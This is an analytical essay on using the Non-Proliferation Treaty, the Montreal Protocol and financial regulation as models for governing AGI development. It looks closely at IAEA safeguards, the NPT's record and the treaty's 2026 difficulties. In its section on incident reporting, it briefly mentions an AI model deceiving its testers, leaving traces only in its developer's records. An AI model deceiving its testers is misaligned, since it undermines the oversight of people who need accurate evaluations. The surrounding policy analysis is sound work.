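# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol and Financial Regulation as Analogies for Governing AGI Development

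## What does it mean to govern AGI by analogy, and how can an analogy be tested?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Nobody has a settled plan for governing the companies and states trying to build one, and people who propose rules usually start from an existing regime, meaning the treaties, bodies, rules and habits that together govern one issue. Three such regimes are the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the regulation of banks and other financial firms. Governing AGI by analogy means copying some part of a regime like these in the hope that it will work similarly for AI. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on why the part worked in the original regime.

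### AGI and the companies trying to build it

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "AGI" in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind recount this history and complain that the field still has no clear way to measure how close anyone is to AGI. They propose splitting cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would score a system on each one against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The scores would distinguish a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties from one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten.

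Other definitions set different standards. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, also uses ten domains but compares AI with a "well-educated adult". Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, in his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, requires all the cognitive capabilities that the brain has. These differences would matter in a law, because a rule that took effect "at AGI" could start to bind in quite different years depending on the definition.

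OpenAI and Microsoft faced this problem in a private contract that tied some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology to the arrival of AGI. The programmer Simon Willison has traced the clause's history. One version required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and ended Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods when the panel agreed or after 2030, whichever came first. The clause was gone by April 2026. A treaty would have many more parties, with less reason to trust each other than two partners with a shared commercial interest.

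Most proposals therefore regulate frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, because they are easier to identify. There are two common ways to define this group. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses a threshold of compute, the computing power used to train a model. Hassabis would use scores on a set of benchmark tests, which a standards body would update regularly. Officials can estimate compute before training starts, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get more capability from less compute. Benchmark scores track capability better, but a model must be trained before anyone can test it.

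In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind, but they make the strongest models with published weights.

Building a frontier model takes chips, data, algorithms and skilled staff. During training, the chips run vast amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it again. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where governments can watch for fissile material, test explosions and missiles. AI chips are also physical and come from a concentrated supply chain, but the weights they produce are digital.

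### The three regimes and who has invoked them

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty offers them access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment by the five to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

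People who cite the nuclear non-proliferation regime as a model for AI usually mean its inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), more than the treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites academic discussions of an IAEA model by Nindler in 2019 and Chesterman in 2021. The best-known version appears in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever about systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They wrote that projects to build such systems would eventually need "something like an IAEA", with authority over any effort above a threshold of capability or compute. The agency could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, but would leave smaller projects alone.

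IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported that Hassabis, later in 2023 and before a British summit on AI safety, said he wanted AI equivalents of the IAEA and the physics laboratory CERN. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that Altman was still making the IAEA comparison at an Indian summit in February 2026, by then stressing that such a body must be able to respond quickly.

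The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits its members to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other substances that destroy stratospheric ozone. Members have tightened the limits repeatedly, restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside the agreement, and set up a fund to help poorer members pay for the change. It is unclear who first applied the protocol to AI, and it comes up less often than the other two analogies. The institutional case studies in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), for instance, cover aviation, particle physics, nuclear energy, climate science and finance, but not the Montreal Protocol.

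Financial regulation has no single founding treaty. National supervisors examine banks and can order them to change course, while international groups such as the Basel Committee agree on standards that governments then write into their own rules. The United States leaves part of the policing of securities firms to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission.

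In 2026, Hassabis proposed an AI standards body modeled on FINRA. Frontier developers would at first voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests could later become a condition of entering the American market. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) noted that others had already suggested FINRA as a model. The chair of the Basel Committee has also urged AI policymakers to learn from finance.

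A scramble in Washington partly prompted the essay. An export-control order had frozen Anthropic's strongest models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Choosing an analogy also means choosing who decides. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared what the heads of the three leading companies were asking for that summer and found that they largely agreed on the problem. Amodei wanted an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency that could block a release from the first day. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body, and Altman a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led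 international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) lists aviation rules and international financial standards alongside the IAEA as Altman's models. All three men ran companies that the new body would regulate, and critics cited in Axios feared rules that would entrench the largest firms. This does not make the analogies wrong, but it is a reason to examine how the institutions work before accepting the comparison.

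### What an analogy is good for

Hatz argues that an analogy has several uses. The most obvious is as a template, where the success of one agency is taken as a reason to build another like it. Her review covers 43 English-language papers and policy reports that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, then followed up the reference lists of what she found. She excluded works that engaged too little with any nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

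The works fall into four problem areas. Some study the early years, when physicists and then governments first tried to control atomic energy. Others study strategy between rival powers. A third group covers international institutions and agreements, mainly the IAEA. The newest group covers domestic safety regulation, including the licensing of nuclear power stations and liability for accidents.

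Across these areas Hatz finds three uses that don't require AI to resemble a bomb:

- Nuclear history is a source of concepts. Hendrycks and co-authors reworked mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by being able to sabotage the necessary infrastructure.
- It can be a warning. Toby Ord's study of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project leads him to reject plans that leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, since secrecy would buy too little time.
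- It can widen the range of options that people take seriously. In 1946 the United States formally proposed international control of atomic energy. The plan failed, but an idea of that size had reached the negotiating table, and some authors now use it to argue for international control of advanced AI.

This helps counter the complaint that the comparison is worthless because AI is software built by private firms. But the review only included works that tried to extract lessons from nuclear history, so it probably includes few people who think there are none to extract. It shows what the analogy can be used for, but provides much less evidence about how often the resulting advice is good.

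Vermeer deals with the template question more directly, by asking which properties of a technology suited it to a given kind of governance. He compares four technologies:

| Technology | Security or safety risks | Civilian and military uses | High barriers to entry | Controllable physical assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Internet | No | Yes | Falling over time | Yes |
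| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer thinks something like the nuclear model could suit AI if it turns out to be dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor. If the risks are minimal, he considers the Internet a better guide, with private engineers setting standards by consensus. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to build, he looks to genetic engineering, where scientists in the 1970s paused certain experiments until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety restrictions.

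He is wary of the encryption case. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined users got it anyway, and some evidence suggests that American firms lost sales. The weakened "export-grade" versions left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023.

Frontier AI fits different rows of this table at different stages. During training it resembles nuclear technology, because it needs scarce hardware and a lot of money. Once someone steals or publishes the weights, it is more like encryption, because the weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Controls modeled on nuclear ones would have to work mainly before that point. The right row may also change as capabilities grow. Amodei thinks cars, aircraft and drugs are the best comparison for now, but that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear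 materials", perhaps relatively soon.

Microsoft proposes asking which functions AI governance needs, instead of searching for the existing institution that fits best. It reached this conclusion after a workshop with specialists on bodies such as the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization, and it named four functions: managing severe risks, setting common standards, building scientific consensus, and widening access to the technology. Because Microsoft sells AI, it may have its own reasons to prefer spreading functions over many bodies to creating a single strong inspectorate. Still, comparing functions avoids some pointless arguments about whether AI is like uranium.

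A function describes what a body should do, but not why anyone complied with it. Civil aviation and nuclear energy both have international standards. If a country neglects the aviation standards, other countries may close their airports to its airlines, whereas a country that breaks nuclear safeguards risks losing its fuel supply and being referred to the UN Security Council. Standards for AI would need their own source of pressure to comply.

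### A four-step test

It helps, then, to go one level down from institutions and functions and ask the same four things of any feature that someone wants to borrow, whether it is an inspection, a trade ban or a rule on bank capital:

1. What exactly is the feature?
2. By what mechanism did it change what states or companies did?
3. What condition did that mechanism need?
4. Does AGI development meet the condition, or could governments make it do so?

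In aircraft accident reporting, the feature is a duty on airlines and others to report accidents and serious incidents to a public authority, which investigates and publishes its findings. The mechanism is learning across a fleet. If investigators find a faulty part, regulators can order every operator of that aircraft type to replace it, and can ground the type in the meantime.

For this to work, accidents have to be noticeable, and people have to agree on what counts as one. Each accident has to be small enough that there is still time to learn from it. The same design must also stay in service for a while, and the regulator must be able to reach its owners.

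AGI development meets the first condition only in part. A plane crash is obvious, but a model that deceives its testers may leave traces only in its developer's records. Either of two proposals would help. Ortega, in a work included in Hatz's review, suggests that developers decide in advance which events they must report, and Amodei would require prompt reports of incidents involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research.

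The second condition holds for near misses and small failures, but not for the kind of disaster that led OpenAI to write in its 2023 post that "we can't just be reactive". The third holds as long as the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can patch or withdraw the model. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, nobody can withdraw every copy. Incident reporting therefore seems well worth borrowing for the smaller failures of models that developers still control, but it would be a poor main defence against the largest failures.

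The third step of the test is the least reliable because each regime happened only once. Hatz repeats two cautions from historians of the early nuclear age. Ord's is that history supplies no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe's is about drawing conclusions from a sample of one. The NPT, for example, came about during a cold war between two superpowers that could destroy each other. Boudreaux, another author in the review, thinks this mutual vulnerability made the treaty possible. That is plausible but can't be checked against a second case, because there has been only one such cold war.

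A partial remedy is to compare cases within each regime, including the states that stayed outside a treaty, the chemicals that were hard to replace and the banks that collapsed under supervision. If a mechanism failed mainly where a condition it was thought to need was missing, there is more reason to believe it needs that condition. But the cases are not independent, since they share a period and often involve the same great powers, so even a consistent pattern supports only moderate confidence.

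## What did the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty achieve, and how much of it was the treaty's doing?

Far fewer states have nuclear weapons than American officials feared in the early 1960s. The NPT usually gets some of the credit, but it took effect alongside alliances, export controls and sanctions that also discouraged proliferation, and many of its members may never have wanted a bomb. Anyone who wants to copy the treaty needs some idea of how much of the result it caused.

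### The bargain

The treaty sorts states by date. Those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Everyone else can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever they have built since. Six articles carry most of the bargain:

| Article | Who it applies to | What it requires or allows |
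|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | They may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help other states to make them |
| II | All other members | They may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | All other members, and exporters | Non-nuclear members accept IAEA safeguards, meaning its accounting and inspection measures; exporters supply nuclear goods to non-nuclear states only under safeguards |
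| IV | All members | They may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those able to do so help others with it |
| VI | All members | They negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament |
| X | All members | They may leave on three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have put their supreme interests at risk |

Some of these obligations are much firmer than others. Articles I and II are flat prohibitions, while Article VI requires only negotiation and sets no deadline. Article IV gives states a broad right to peaceful use. Carl Robichaud points out in the magazine Asterisk that this can include national plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, which can also make the material for a bomb. A state can therefore get close to a weapon without breaking the treaty and then withdraw under Article X, which leaves it to that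 state to judge whether events are extraordinary enough to justify leaving.

The treaty has no penalties of its own. If inspectors report a breach, other governments have to decide whether to respond.

### The record

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that "15 or 20 or 25" might have them in the 1970s. Robichaud traces the warning to a secret study that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had delivered a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire weapons by 1973 (China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel), with many others following as costs fell.

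Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. McNamara's list was fairly good, since four of his eight states did build weapons, although only China and Israel had done so by 1973. The bigger error was predicting a second wave of proliferation, which never came. The CIA made a similar mistake after India's first test in 1974, when it named ten more states with the potential and the incentive to follow. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired weapons since.

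Many forecasters had assumed that technology was the main obstacle. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. Today, by Robichaud's count, about two dozen countries keep some of the necessary capability as a hedge without building weapons.

Several states also gave up nuclear weapons or their plans to build them. Sweden, Canada and Australia were among a dozen that seriously considered or pursued a bomb from the 1950s onwards. South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil in return for economic and security assistance. Secret programmes in Iraq, Libya and Syria ended less voluntarily. UN teams destroyed Iraq's after the 1991 Gulf War, Libya renounced its own in 2003, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor in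 2007.

The treaty now has about 190 members, but several important countries declined to join at first. France, China, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined later. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three have nuclear weapons.

North Korea, the only state to have withdrawn from the treaty, left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* can therefore say that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. The claim is true, but it is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it seems, because a government set on having a bomb had good reason to stay out, and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium while it was still a member.

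Other governments have also done little to discourage further withdrawals from the treaty. The UN Security Council imposed increasingly severe sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, but Ford, writing in the Fletcher Forum, describes the global response to withdrawal in general as almost nonexistent. In 2008 South Korea and the United States called on all states to end nuclear cooperation with any country that withdrew.

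### Members and non-members compared

By 2016, at least thirteen statistical studies had looked for a link between the treaty and proliferation. In a tally by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

A companion CSIS essay, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains why the question is so hard to settle. Weapons programmes are secret, so nobody is sure when some of them began or ended. Few states have built a bomb, so classifying a few events differently can change a study's findings. The most serious problem is that countries choose whether to join.

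The essay describes three imaginary countries that signed the treaty. The first never wanted a bomb and signed because membership brought technology and approval without requiring it to give up anything it wanted. The second wanted a bomb but joined under pressure from its allies, and was then held back by inspections and the threat of sanctions. In the third, a new government wanted a bomb and regretted that its predecessor had signed, but could not leave the treaty without revealing its plans. The treaty restrained the second and third countries but made no difference to the first. All three look alike in the data, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it.

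Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to get around this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then paired country-years (one country in one year) that were very similar on this and other measures, except that one country was a member and the other was not. From these pairs, they estimated that the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

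Matching can only adjust for measured differences between countries. A leader who privately wants a bomb makes a country less likely to join the treaty and more likely to start a weapons programme. If the data don't capture the leader's wishes, the analysis will overestimate the treaty's effect. It could also underestimate the effect if allies put the most pressure to join on the countries they most suspected, because members would then include more would-be proliferators than the non-members they were matched with.

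The study's sensitivity tests suggest that a hidden factor would need to have quite a large effect to reverse the result. A smaller one could still shrink the estimate a lot. The study is therefore decent evidence that membership reduced proliferation, but much weaker evidence that it did so by a factor of nearly six.

Comparing members with non-members also doesn't show how either group would have behaved without the treaty. The treaty may have restrained non-members too, by reassuring their neighbours or making exporters more careful with everyone, and the comparison would miss that part of its effect.

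### Alliances, suppliers and superpowers

Many members were also under other pressures. After India's test, the United States repeated its promises to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. Robichaud calls these arrangements transactional because a state that wanted protection had to forgo nuclear weapons.

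This explanation fits West Germany and Japan, two of the industrial countries on McNamara's list. It fits Sweden less well, since Sweden was formally neutral and had no such guarantee. It is also unclear which part of an alliance produced the restraint. In *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), the historian Hal Brands wonders how much of West Germany's and South Korea's restraint came from the American promise to defend them and how much from the American troops stationed there.

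Supplier controls tightened in the same years. In 1974 exporting states drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and the group now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group began to agree on voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. These steps made a bomb slower, riskier and more expensive to build. They did not stop Pakistan, but Robichaud thinks they held up surprisingly well even against the smuggling network of A.Q. Khan, who is often called the father of Pakistan's bomb. The effect of supplier controls was partly the treaty's doing, because the trigger list put the export rule in Article III into practice.

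Sanctions have a mixed record against determined states such as North Korea. Their main effect may have been to deter other governments from ever starting a weapons programme, which is very hard to observe. Great powers also applied pressure selectively. Brands quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, who said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". American officials first tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building a bomb. When that failed, they pressed these countries to keep their weapons hidden and untested.

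Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine several of these explanations into one theory. They compare the two superpowers to a cartel. Each had seen new nuclear states upset the politics of its own alliance, and neither wanted to restrain its allies while the other took advantage. The superpowers therefore worked together to coerce the states that held out. Coercion took so much effort and so many resources that they could sustain it only if most states complied voluntarily, and the treaty's bargain gave those states a reason to comply. Coe and Vaynman support the theory with the history of the negotiations and a data set of superpower reactions when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime reduced proliferation substantially.

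On this account, the treaty and great-power pressure depended on each other, so it is partly a mistake to ask which deserves the credit. Leopoldo Nuti, another historian in the Maddux collection, thinks this theory neglects the wider Cold War. He puts more weight on Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany, and on the moment when each superpower became able to destroy the other and both had to accept the status quo in Europe. If Nuti is right, the regime grew out of a particular military stalemate, which would be much harder to reproduce than shared opposition to newcomers.

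Neither version easily explains why China, France, Argentina and Brazil joined the treaty after the Cold War, or why its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, after its initial 25-year term. CSIS takes these events as a sign that something besides superpower collusion was holding the regime together, but leaves open what it was. Robichaud suggests it was a norm, because most governments had come to see nuclear weapons as having little military or political value. Regional agreements reinforced that norm. All 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from the region, so each could show its neighbours that it was not racing them to build a bomb.

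### What the treaty plausibly added

Sceptics such as the political scientist Richard Betts regard the treaty as an effect of non-proliferation. They argue that states that had already decided against the bomb signed it, and that it could not bind a state that felt its survival was at stake.

CSIS's best reply is that without the treaty, most states would have had no general duty to open their nuclear sites to inspectors. A state has less reason to start a weapons programme if it expects inspectors to find it. Inspections also gave other governments information they could act on. IAEA reports from 2003 onwards described Iran's hidden programme in detail, and governments used them when they imposed sanctions. The agency also checked that Libya had disarmed.

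Iraq, the treaty's worst failure, limits this argument. It was a member under safeguards, yet in 1991 coalition forces found a covert weapons programme there that may have been less than a year from a first test. Inspectors had missed the programme, and the war that exposed it was fought over Kuwait. The IAEA strengthened its methods afterwards, but still largely missed the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

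Membership also gives other states an agreed rule to enforce. When the United States objects to a member's enrichment plant, it can accuse that state of breaking its word rather than just complain about another government's conduct. Leaving the treaty is itself a warning sign. Fuhrmann and Lupu add that the operators of nuclear power stations have a business reason to press their own government to comply.

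It seems likely that most states did not want a bomb badly enough to build one, that alliances and threats stopped several that might have, and that the treaty made it easier both to abstain and to enforce. A fair guess is that it prevented a few nuclear-armed states, not the whole difference between today's nine and the 25 Kennedy warned of. In terms of the test set out earlier, the mechanism required most states to be willing to go without the weapon and the strongest powers to agree on stopping the rest.

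### The treaty in late 2026

The agreement among the strongest powers is now in poor shape. Members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty, and the last three conferences ended without an agreed document. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States blocked consensus in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and that Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

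The third failure came on 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York. The draft stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the magazine anonymously that the American delegation had insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the text forward and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

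Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the deadlock on a single regional issue and argues that these conferences should not focus on such disputes. Viet said Iran was a very important reason but that other sections had caused difficulties too. A failed conference leaves every legal obligation in place, so it is weak evidence about whether more states will seek weapons. It does show that members can no longer agree even on how to describe the treaty's problems.

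Iran is the more direct test, because it is a member of the treaty and inspectors have lost track of its nuclear material. The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2025. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that year and again in 2026, in a war that began on 28 February. A memorandum in June was supposed to end the fighting, but the two sides did not reach a final agreement within the 60 days it allowed, which ended in August.

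In September 2026, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States told the IAEA Board in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* that inspectors had not entered any declared Iranian nuclear facility since June. For over a year the agency had been unable to see Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium, and did not know the exact location of a fourth declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. The four governments called for a resolution to complete the procedure that follows a finding of non-compliance. The Board then reported Iran to the UN Security Council, according to a headline in the October 2026 issue of *Arms Control Today*.

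Iran disputes nearly all of this. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, its ambassador, Najafi (2026), said that Iran had not suspended its obligations but could not perform them under attack, and that the IAEA had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. Najafi added that the agency had never reported the diversion of even one gram of material. The four governments replied that the agency saw no current technical or safety obstacle to the inspectors' return.

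The point about diversion settles little, because inspectors who cannot reach the uranium can neither report a diversion nor rule one out. Iran's complaint about the attacks is harder to dismiss. Under Article III, states open their sites in exchange for some confidence that others will treat peaceful activity as peaceful. If membership does not protect inspected sites from bombing, other governments, even those that think Iran cheated, may see less value in inspection.

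Iran was still a party to the treaty in late November 2026. In September Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, had said that Iran had not decided whether to leave and that its decision would depend on Washington's behaviour (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, the head of the parliament's national security committee, said that withdrawal bills were ready and that members could pass one urgently once the country's leadership decided. The foreign ministry's spokesman said that the treaty applied to Iran as long as it was a member. NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026) reports both statements. If Iran decided to leave, Article X would still require three months' notice.

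### The disarmament promise

The nuclear-weapon states' record on disarmament under Article VI is much worse than the record on proliferation. When the Cold War ended, more than twenty years after the treaty opened for signature, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other. The United States and Russia have since dismantled most of them, largely through bilateral agreements and unilateral decisions.

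That process has now stalled. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. President Trump had declined a Russian proposal to keep observing the treaty's central limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. Trump said he wanted a broader arrangement that included China, which is building up its arsenal quickly. He has also threatened to resume nuclear testing. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns of a three-way arms race that could also undermine non-proliferation.

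The treaty's membership grew from 46 states to 91 by 1975 and kept growing while the superpowers held large arsenals, which suggests that most countries did not make their own restraint conditional on disarmament. Article VI, the disarmament clause, may still have helped, because a treaty that openly let five states keep their weapons forever might have attracted fewer members, though there is no way to check.

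Non-nuclear members had more leverage before 1995 because they could threaten to let the treaty lapse. They gave up that leverage when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. A state that objects to the arsenals of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states can now complain at a review conference or withdraw under Article X, but it has few options in between.

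## How does nuclear inspection work, and could computing power be inspected in the same way?

Inspection is the part of the nuclear regime that people most often want to copy for AI. By mid-2025 the IAEA (2025) had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, though the five recognised nuclear-weapon states open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI inspectorate would need something to count in place of uranium, and a way to count it that rival governments would tolerate.

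### How inspectors account for nuclear material

A state begins by declaring how much nuclear material it has, in what form and where, and by describing each facility that handles it. Under the rules in the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a state must send preliminary information about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors use the plans to decide where to take measurements.

Accounting then works much like a shop's stocktaking. The operator sends in an itemised list of everything on the site, and the IAEA compares it with earlier lists and with its own measurements, as Krawec explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026). The basic sum is:

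unaccounted-for material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

When nuclear material is in fuel rods, inspectors can count the rods, and none should be missing. Powders and liquids are harder to account for because every measurement has some error. If a plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements were off by 1%, 80 kg could appear to be missing even if none had been taken.

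Whether a gap like that matters depends on how much material a bomb needs. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with at least 20% of that isotope. The paper gap at the imaginary plant would equal ten significant quantities, so accounting alone is not enough at large plants.

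Inspectors also work to deadlines, since it is of little use to discover a diversion after the state has built its bomb. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal components:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as oxides, other compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks |
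| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months |

These times are deliberately pessimistic because they assume the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed with substitute materials and has built the rest of the weapon. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency can accept longer deadlines in states where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

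Inspectors can't visit every store of plutonium once a week, so they leave seals and cameras behind. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container since the last visit, though it does not keep anyone out. If nobody has opened the container, the inspectors need not measure its contents again. In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images.

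The system works by deterrence. A government has less reason to take 8 kilograms of material if it expects inspectors to notice the loss in time for other governments to react. This works only if inspectors can measure the material, the link between quantity and danger is stable, and the state has no second supply that inspectors don't know about.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited the reactors and fuel that Iraq had declared at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found that the nuclear material matched Iraq's records. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a uranium enrichment programme in buildings it had not declared, some of them on the same site. The IAEA could in theory demand a "special inspection" of other places, but in practice it checked whether declarations were correct and rarely whether they were complete.

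The agency's Board of Governors responded in 1992 by reaffirming the agency's right to carry out special inspections at undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved the model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state can choose to sign. A state with a protocol in force must also declare more of its activities, including its uranium mines, its manufacture of centrifuge parts and its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, often at a day's notice, and wipe surfaces to check for the microscopic particles that enrichment leaves behind.

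Inspectors still need to know where to look. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) describes how they combine tips from national intelligence agencies with their own limited information, then investigate the suspect site. They do this much more often in states with an Additional Protocol, where it is politically easier to request access.

The IAEA now combines all of this evidence to evaluate the state as a whole, roughly once a year. Krawec divides the evidence into what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other sources, including news reports, scientific papers, trade data and information from other governments. Analysts look for contradictions between the three. To go undetected, a false declaration has to match the satellite images, import records and dust samples, which is much harder than keeping one set of accounts consistent.

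Even so, it takes a long time to conclude that a state is hiding nothing. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that the IAEA had drawn this "broader conclusion" for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Inspectors can prove a violation by finding a single secret plant, but they can't rule one out however many clean visits they make. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists this asymmetry among the main difficulties of checking compliance with an AI agreement.

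### Syria and the limits of enforcement

Inspectors' findings go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. Thirteen of the seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies*. If the Board thinks a state has broken its agreement, it can report the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

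In Syria, the inspectors' suspicions were right, but almost nothing followed. Inspectors visited the bombed site at Dair Alzour in June 2008, nine months after the Israeli air strike. The Board of the IAEA (2011) complained that Syria had since refused to engage substantively about what the building had been. The United States urged the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, to request a special inspection, but he never did. North Korea had responded to the last such request, in 1993, by announcing that it would leave the treaty.

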